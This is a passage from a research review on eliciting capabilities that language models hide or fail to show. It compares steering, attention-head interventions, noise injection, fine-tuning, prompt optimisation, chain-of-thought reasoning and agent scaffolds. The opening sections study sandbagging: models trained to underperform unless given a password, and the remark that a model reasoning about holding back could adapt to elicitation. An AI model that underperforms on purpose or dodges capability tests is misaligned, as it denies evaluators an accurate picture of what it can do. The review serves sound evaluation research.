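In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on a more robust kind, called circuit-broken models. Circuit-broken models are trained further to change their internal states when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability in both kinds, but steering did not. On code generation with the circuit-broken model, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore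 recommended fine-tuning where possible.

Contrary to the earlier verdict, steering can work about as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set the model's internal state along one direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed vector. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% on two of the models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, but only 44% on a third.

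The method needs a few examples of the model's internal state while it answers honestly, which the researchers obtained here by using the password. In a test without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. The results are therefore better evidence of how the lock works than of what an evaluator could do with an unknown model. Le and colleagues also recovered at least 92% of the gap on three programming models with ordinary password locks, but they did not test whether steering can recover programming ability from a circuit-broken model.

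### Interventions on attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in underperformance. They treated two heads as connected if their outputs varied together across 400 questions, and sorted the heads into closely connected groups. When they told a model to answer wrongly, heads became less connected within their groups. The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections.

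Switching off selected heads raised the MMLU accuracy of Mistral-24B from 24.3% to 53.0% and that of Qwen3-32B from 27.3% to 64.8%, even though the prompt still told the models to answer wrongly. Switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Across the four models tested, accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points.

In a second version, the researchers trained a small adjustment to each selected head. The table compares this version with other methods on MMLU. In the started-answer method, the evaluator begins the model's response with words that commit it to giving the correct answer. All the methods that train weights used four demonstrations.

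| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 27.3% | 47.3% | 16.5% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 15.6% | 73.0% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Started answer | 30.8% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 27.8% |
| Random noise in the weights | 33.0% | 56.5% | 45.9% | 40.7% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 64.9% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 74.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.1% | 63.6% | 62.4% | not tested |
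| Trained adjustment to selected heads | 71.4% | 70.3% | 63.7% | 76.8% |

The head adjustments did best on three of the four models. Their main advantage was stability. With four demonstrations, scores from full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, compared with 1.3 for the head adjustments. With 16 demonstrations, full fine-tuning became stable and scored slightly higher, at 73.8% against 71.5%. An evaluator with 16 demonstrations may not need the head adjustments.

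With five examples, Mistral-24B scored 6.4% on ARC, a test of school science, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose a model avoids the right answer whenever it knows it and otherwise guesses among four options. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, it scores $(1-k)/4$, so a score of 6.4% implies that it knows about 74% of them. Scoring software may count an unreadable answer as wrong, so this estimate holds only if every response names one of the options. If they all do, a score well below chance is evidence of ability.

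Niyigaba and colleagues also retested two models of each kind from *The Elicitation Game*, all built on Mistral:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Started answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
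| Low-rank adaptation | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Trained adjustment to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The paper reports no scores with the password, so its table does not show what share of each gap a method recovered. Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, probably because there was too little data. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that removing a multiple-choice lock can take a few hundred demonstrations.

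The effect of random noise also depends on the lock. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found that noise raised the scores of two password-locked models about threefold and fivefold. These were the best results from many noise levels and several random draws, but luck alone could hardly explain gains that large. On the eleven models of Le and colleagues, however, noise recovered no more than 3% of the gap.

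### The lock as a prior

On the inference account, the password is decisive evidence that strong answers will follow. If the model withholds strong answers only because it gives them a low prior probability, other evidence should be able to replace the password. Suppose the strong behaviour answers 60% of questions correctly and the weak behaviour 25%. Each correct demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the strong behaviour by 2.4. If those odds start at one in a million, five demonstrations raise them to only about 1 in 12,500, and it takes 16 to make them even.

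The prediction holds for the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, where five examples worked as well as any other method in the table. It also holds for Qwen3-32B, where five examples outweighed an explicit instruction to answer wrongly. The steering results are consistent with it too. Le and colleagues used school science questions to find the steering direction, which also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. The lock therefore seems to be separate from the knowledge it hides, as a prior is separate from a likelihood. Accuracy also stayed low until the steering strength passed a threshold and then rose steeply, much as behaviour changes near the crossover point in the belief dynamics model.

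But the absence of the password is also decisive evidence, because during locking a prompt without it always led to weak answers. An ideal predictor of that data would therefore never switch to strong answers, whatever demonstrations it read. Where demonstrations do work, the model must still rely on a pattern from its earlier training, that correct answers tend to follow correct answers. In the MMLU experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues, the prompts used for locking already contained one correct example. Since such an example was equally common before strong and weak answers, it should have lost its value as evidence. They report that few-shot prompting sometimes failed to close the gap on MMLU, while fine-tuning usually closed it.

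The prediction fails in other cases. The model that Taylor and colleagues locked on many tasks gained less from a range of prompts, some with worked examples, than some models without a hidden capability did. Yet fine-tuning it on one demonstration restored its full performance. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few *weak* answers slightly raised accuracy on two of their four tasks, though much less than good demonstrations did. Weak answers are evidence for the weak behaviour, so they should not have helped. The training probably disturbed the lock in some way unrelated to what the answers showed.

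Circuit-broken models are the hardest case for the theory. Five examples left both the base and instruction-tuned versions near chance. The extra training may have damaged the capability, leaving little to elicit. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that a test model's low score may come from such a loss. Damage cannot be the main cause in the base version, because starting the model's answer for it raised its score to 60.8%, slightly above the password-locked version. The instruction-tuned version reached only 39.2% at best, and the table does not show whether the rest of its ability is missing or just hard to elicit.

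Le and colleagues checked their own circuit-broken model for damage. With the password, its accuracy was within four points of the original model's, so the capability was intact. But fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, and a tuned soft prompt at most 2%. The password was a hard prompt that worked, yet neither method found a substitute for it. The theory can predict that a suitable prompt exists, but not that a search will find it.

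They also found that multiple-choice scoring can hide a failure to recover a usable ability. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, their steering method appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the method recovered 35% of the gap with coherent answers.

### How artificial gaps differ from natural ones

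Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why a capability gap that arises naturally may be harder to close than one created by training. Their models had just been trained to give strong answers after the password, so those answers were probably easier to elicit than an ability an ordinary model rarely shows. The locked models also imitated a weak model that made real attempts at the task, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on. They conclude that their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance.

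Even a model that underperforms deliberately may not resemble a password-locked one. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that reasons about whether to hold back could adapt to elicitation attempts. The cause of the underperformance also matters. Le and colleagues took a steering direction from models told to answer wrongly and applied it to password-locked models, which recovered about 0% of the performance gap. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) accordingly compares four kinds of lock across 48 models.

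The gaps also differ in size. The locks that Le and colleagues tested hid 77 to 98 points of accuracy, whereas better prompts added about six points on average in Aali and colleagues' tests of ordinary models. A method that closes a 90-point gap caused by a single switch may do little for a six-point gap with many small causes. Fine-tuning on one demonstration sometimes helps ordinary models too. In Taylor and colleagues' study, it raised one model that was hiding nothing by 10 points on difficult science questions, so a large gain from fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was hiding a capability.

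Password-locked models are more useful for showing that an elicitation method is weak than that it is strong. If a method fails to recover an ability that researchers know the model has, evaluators have good reason not to treat scores obtained with it as an upper limit on what a model can do. But a method may succeed only because the lock was easy to remove.

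## Prompting, fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning compared in ordinary models

Ordinary models have no password, so researchers can only try several methods on the same model and task and compare the scores. The inference account roughly predicts that the scores should differ a lot when the usual prompt points the model to the wrong task, and only a little when the question itself or earlier training already makes the task clear.

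### Optimised prompts and reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of improving Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on six benchmarks. The paper's own method, also called GEPA, improves prompts automatically. It shows a language model some attempts at the task, with scores and written feedback such as error messages, and asks the model to rewrite the instructions. It keeps prompts that score highest on at least one practice problem, so the search does not get stuck refining a single early success.

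The table compares GEPA with MIPROv2, an older program that chooses demonstrations as well as instructions, and with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. All the methods used the same data and software around the model. GRPO made 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA made between about 1,800 and 7,100.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
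| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3% | 55.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3% | 47.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private details) | 80.8% | 81.6% | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 20.0% | 38.0% | 32.0% |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7% | 46.6% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9% | 36.2% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
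| Average | 45.2% | 47.8% | 48.9% | 54.9% |

GEPA gained 11 to 20 points on the first three benchmarks and only 2 to 5 on the others. It may have helped more where the starting prompt left the task unclear. In one step of HotpotQA, for example, the model reads a summary of search results and writes a second search query. The starting prompt only named the input and output fields. An optimised prompt told the model to write a query that would find documents the first search had missed, and not to simply rephrase the original question. A mathematics problem already makes clear what the model should do. On AIME, GRPO gained 10.7 points and GEPA 4.7, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

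This fits the inference account, but the pattern is weaker for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA again gained most on HotpotQA, from 38% to 69%, but gained 10 points on AIME and only 5 on HoVer. The account also doesn't explain why GRPO gained just one point on HotpotQA, since reinforcement learning should also be able to shift a prior. One likely reason is that GRPO received only a score for each attempt, while GEPA also received the written feedback. The result is therefore poor evidence that prompts beat reinforcement learning in general.

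The content of a prompt seems to transfer between models better than its phrasing. A clear description of a task should help any model that understands it. Prompts that GEPA optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 62.0%, most of the way to the 65.2% it reached with prompts optimised for it directly. *The language of prompting* (2023) varied the wording and grammar of prompts for older models and found that individual prompts did not transfer between models.

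An optimised prompt can also give a model new knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for a specialised AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of correction, its programs used 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity on average. A single prompt optimised by GEPA raised this to 26.9%. But the feedback during the search could include passages from technical manuals, so the prompt may have given GPT-4o knowledge it lacked. GEPA also developed the prompt on the same tasks used to score it. An evaluator can at least read an optimised prompt to see whether it contains facts or only a better description of the task.

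If a prompt and reinforcement learning both shift the same prior, their gains should overlap when the two are combined. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports results of this kind on a hard version of HoVer. Reinforcement learning with a prompt optimised beforehand reached 18.7%, no better than reinforcement learning without one, and a much larger budget for the prompt search did not help. Re-optimising the prompt repeatedly during training raised the score to 22.9%.

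The best prompt also changed when the weights changed. The jointly trained model's accuracy fell from 21.2% to 17.9% when the researchers gave it a prompt optimised for the base model. Wenliang and colleagues had found that the best prompt for a coin predictor depends on what else the model has learned, and the same seems to hold here. An evaluator who has found a good prompt for one version of a model should repeat the search on the next version.

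### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found cases where fine-tuning, which evaluators often treat as the most powerful elicitation method, did much worse than a prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning.

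One dataset consisted of 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...". In the test, the model had to choose which of four names matched one of these celebrities' descriptions. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although guessing would have scored 25%. It tended to choose the names of other celebrities that had appeared after descriptions in training.

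Prompting had a smaller advantage on other data. In one test, the researchers wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning on reversed facts and simple deductions, even though the prompt contained only an eighth of the articles. Both methods did badly when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

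Fine-tuning worked much better when Lampinen and colleagues also trained on rephrasings, reversals and logical consequences of the facts, which they had a language model write. This often matched or beat putting the facts in the prompt. The added text contained no new information about the invented world, but it stated outright what the fine-tuned model would otherwise have had to infer.

These experiments covered only one model and measured how well it used new facts, not whether it was hiding facts it already knew. Still, a low score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model would fail with the same information in its prompt, so evaluators should test both methods when the material fits in a prompt. Describing learning in terms of priors and likelihoods does not predict the difference between the methods, because the facts were the same in both.

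### Whether wording still matters

In 2023, *The language of prompting* found that rewording a prompt could still change instruction-tuned models' scores by more than five points, even on tasks they had seen in training. Newer results suggest that the average effect is smaller, at least on familiar benchmarks. When Aali and colleagues kept HELM's usual instruction but changed the layout around it, the average score over six models and seven benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 61.4%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning then raised it to 66.2%. Most of the total gain therefore came from letting the models write more before answering, which adds computation as well as changing the prompt.

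Some effects were much larger than the average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the new layout alone raised Llama 3.3 70B from 40.4% to 55.8%. It also raised o3 Mini from 57.6% to 66.6%, although that model had been trained to reason and was insensitive to prompts on other benchmarks. An automatic search can also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama scored 68.5% with a plain request for reasoning and 56.5% with the prompt that MIPROv2 selected.

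Instructions that help one model may not help its successor. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested three prompts on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. One gave only the problem, one added a request to think step by step, and one added strict rules, such as a ban on using common sense.

| Model | Problem only | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (100 problems) | 88% | 93% | 97% |
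| GPT-5 (1,317 problems) | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan calls this a "prompting inversion" and argues that the rules made the stronger model too literal. In one example, GPT-5 took "two times older" to mean three times the age. But GPT-5 did no worse with the rules than with the problem alone, and the rules' lead on GPT-4o was four problems, which could be chance. It is also unclear which model Khan tested, because the identifier given for GPT-5 is dated ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The results justify retesting old prompts on new models but do not establish a general law.

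A deliberate search can still find wording that sharply lowers a score. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for instructions that kept the task intact but reduced accuracy. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the answer placeholder instead of replacing it with an answer. Its mathematical ability had presumably not changed, but the scoring software did not distinguish this formatting error from a wrong answer.

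Differences in results between prompt wordings have therefore probably shrunk on average, though some are still large. There is less evidence for 2026 models, but Ji and colleagues found that a persona made GPT-5.4 break many more format rules, so wording can still affect newer models. A proper test of the trend would run the same prompts on several generations of models. Of these comparisons, only Khan's small study tried this.

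### Why written steps add computing power

Step-by-step reasoning can let a model solve problems that it would fail however the prompt was worded. A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel and passes each one through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence, however long the problem is. If it writes down intermediate results, each new token becomes input to the next pass, so the number of sequential operations grows with the length of the text it writes.

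Suppose a prompt lists a long series of swaps between five cups and asks for their final order. A model that writes the order after every swap needs only the previous order and one swap for each step. A model that answers immediately must combine all the swaps inside its layers. It can merge many of them in parallel, so a deep network might manage a long list. But the number of layers needed probably grows with the length of the list, so any given network would fail on a long enough one.

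Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power such steps add. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model may write before answering. Their main result is

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

$\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in $t(n)$ steps. The left side means that this set includes every problem a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to $t(n)$. The proof uses a transformer that records one step of the machine with each token. The right side means that no transformer can solve a problem in that many steps if the problem requires memory growing faster than $t(n) + \log n$.

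| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that highly parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Possibly slightly more, but no practical example is known |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of remembered states, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in $n$ (such as $n^2$) | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

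For an input of 1,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 10. The theory concerns growth with input length and gives no token limit for a particular test, but it suggests that a brief explanation of fixed length adds little on long sequential problems.

The claim that transformers cannot solve the cups problem without written steps depends on an unproved conjecture that most specialists accept. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

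If an evaluator demands an immediate answer, the network is limited to what it can compute in one pass, and neither better examples nor fine-tuning can remove that limit. The inference account does not include this limit because its ideal predictor has unlimited computing power and would gain nothing from writing out steps.

### Steps that connect separate facts

Written steps can also help when a single pass would have been enough. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes this to the structure of the training data. Articles about France name its capital, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few texts discuss the climate of France's capital in those words. A model may therefore learn both facts without learning to connect them. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can then describe the climate of Paris, which its training data often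 covers.

In their simplest case, a variable $A$ influences $B$, which influences $C$. The model has seen $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, but never $A$ with $C$. It can still estimate the connection by going through $B$:

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ form a chain in which each variable is 0 or 1 and matches the one before it 90% of the time. If $A$ is 1, $C$ is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model with no direct evidence of how $A$ and $C$ are related would answer 0.5. If it has learned each link as 85% instead of 90%, reasoning through $B$ gives 0.745, which is much closer to the correct answer. Prystawski and colleagues prove that for chains of this kind, reasoning through the intermediate variables always has a smaller systematic error than answering directly. The proof assumes a training objective that pulls the model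 towards even odds wherever it has no data.

They then trained small transformers on samples from networks of 100 variables. Each sample contained only variables close to one another in the network, and certain pairs never appeared together. The transformers were far more accurate on those pairs when they generated other variables first, and they usually generated useful ones without guidance. Generating irrelevant variables first did not help.

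Step-by-step reasoning stopped helping when the training data changed. If each sample contained nearly all the variables, direct answers were about as good. If the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the transformers never learned reliable links to chain together. Training on local samples and then reasoning step by step also required less data. A transformer that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy, even when its training samples included the tested pairs.

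This explanation is closer to the inference account, because it also starts from what a model learns by predicting text. It implies that steps should help most on questions that connect facts rarely found together. Aali and colleagues' results broadly fit this. Averaged over their six models, asking for reasoning added 9.6 points on MedCalc-Bench, where a model must find values in a patient's notes and put them into a formula. It added only about 2.7 points on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions that depend more on recall. But HeadQA scores were already around 86%, which left less room for improvement, and the limits on a single pass could also explain the difference.

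### Reasoning by prompt and by training

Asking a model to think step by step helps only if it would not have done so anyway. In the tests by Aali and colleagues, the request raised the average score of Qwen3 4B from 49.3% to 59.0% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 65.1% to 69.4%. It did not help o3 Mini, whose average went from 73.2% to 72.7%, because that model already reasons before answering.

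On the inference account, the prompt makes a worked solution more probable, and the model then computes the answer by writing out the steps. Training can make this change permanent. It can also make the individual steps more reliable, which a request for them cannot, though researchers still dispute how much reinforcement learning adds beyond what the base model could sometimes do. Some of the apparent prompting gap in older models is therefore no longer visible in newer ones, which reason step by step by default.

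The gap can reappear if an evaluator switches a reasoning mode off or cuts it short with a low token limit, and no prompt wording will fully make up for that. The gains that McFadyen and colleagues found on some benchmarks suggest that the token budget can matter more for current models than the choice between two sensible prompts.

### Tools and agent scaffolds

Agent tasks add further ways to miss what a model can do. In the GAIA tests by Starace, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the harder tasks with a simple loop that alternates between thinking and using tools, and 84% with a scaffold that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all the same model. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 percentage points on the same tasks.

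The two structured scaffolds did better than the simple loop with fewer tool calls. Averaged over the five models, they made about 9 and 6 calls per attempt on the harder tasks, while the simple loop made 22. When a tool returned an error, they still reached a correct answer 57% and 51% of the time, compared with 38% for the simple loop. A plan or a reviewer may keep one failed step from ruining the whole attempt, although Starace did not test this.

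Adding structure can also lower scores. On the easier tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% when it had to write a complete plan before acting, about 23 points below its best scaffold. Every model ran with its reasoning mode off. A planning step might help less when a model can plan in its own reasoning, so the 28-point gap for Opus may overstate what a better scaffold would gain in normal use.

Starace cites an earlier large scaffold gap from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The inference account does not estimate the size of either gap. It describes how a model responds to a given text, but a scaffold keeps changing the text as it runs, and a search tool adds information that was in neither the prompt nor the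 weights.

### Predicting a gap before measuring it

A theory of elicitation would be most useful if it could predict a model's score under a method that takes many resources from its results under one that takes few. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) came closest to this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, without using a theory of inference. They collected the scores of 77 base models on standard benchmarks and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first, which alone captured almost 80%, is roughly a measure of general ability.

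They then related these numbers to accuracy on a new task. In most of their fits, the formula reduces to

$$\log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}} \approx \beta^\top S + \alpha,$$

where $S$ contains a model's three numbers, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each elicitation method. The predicted gap between two methods is the distance between their curves.

With made-up constants and a single measure of ability $s$, the log odds might be $0.5s - 3$ for a simple prompt and $s - 3$ for step-by-step reasoning:

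| Ability $s$ | Simple prompt | Step by step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 8 | 73% | 99% | 26 points |

The gap between methods first grows with model ability, then shrinks as the better method approaches 100%. This could help explain why some studies find larger gaps in stronger models and others find smaller ones.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K by fitting it to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate for prompts with plain examples, prompts with worked reasoning, and a vote among five reasoned answers. The researchers left GSM8K out of the scores used to measure ability, so that measure did not already include the result. The method's predictions were more reliable than those based on model size or training compute,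 an advantage that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also reports. Twelve well-chosen models were enough to reproduce the main trends.

This still requires someone to run the stronger method on a range of weaker models first, so it cannot predict the effect of an untried technique. The tests with reasoning covered base models that are now old. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* also makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, but it bases them on models' release dates and Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength. It does not use a model's score with a simple prompt to predict its score with a better scaffold.

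A narrow literature search found no study that used only a model's prompted scores to predict its score after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, before anyone had run that training. The closest result from the inference theories comes from Arora and colleagues, who extrapolated a many-shot curve from its first 5%. They used an artificial language and predicted the effect of adding more examples, not of switching to a different method.
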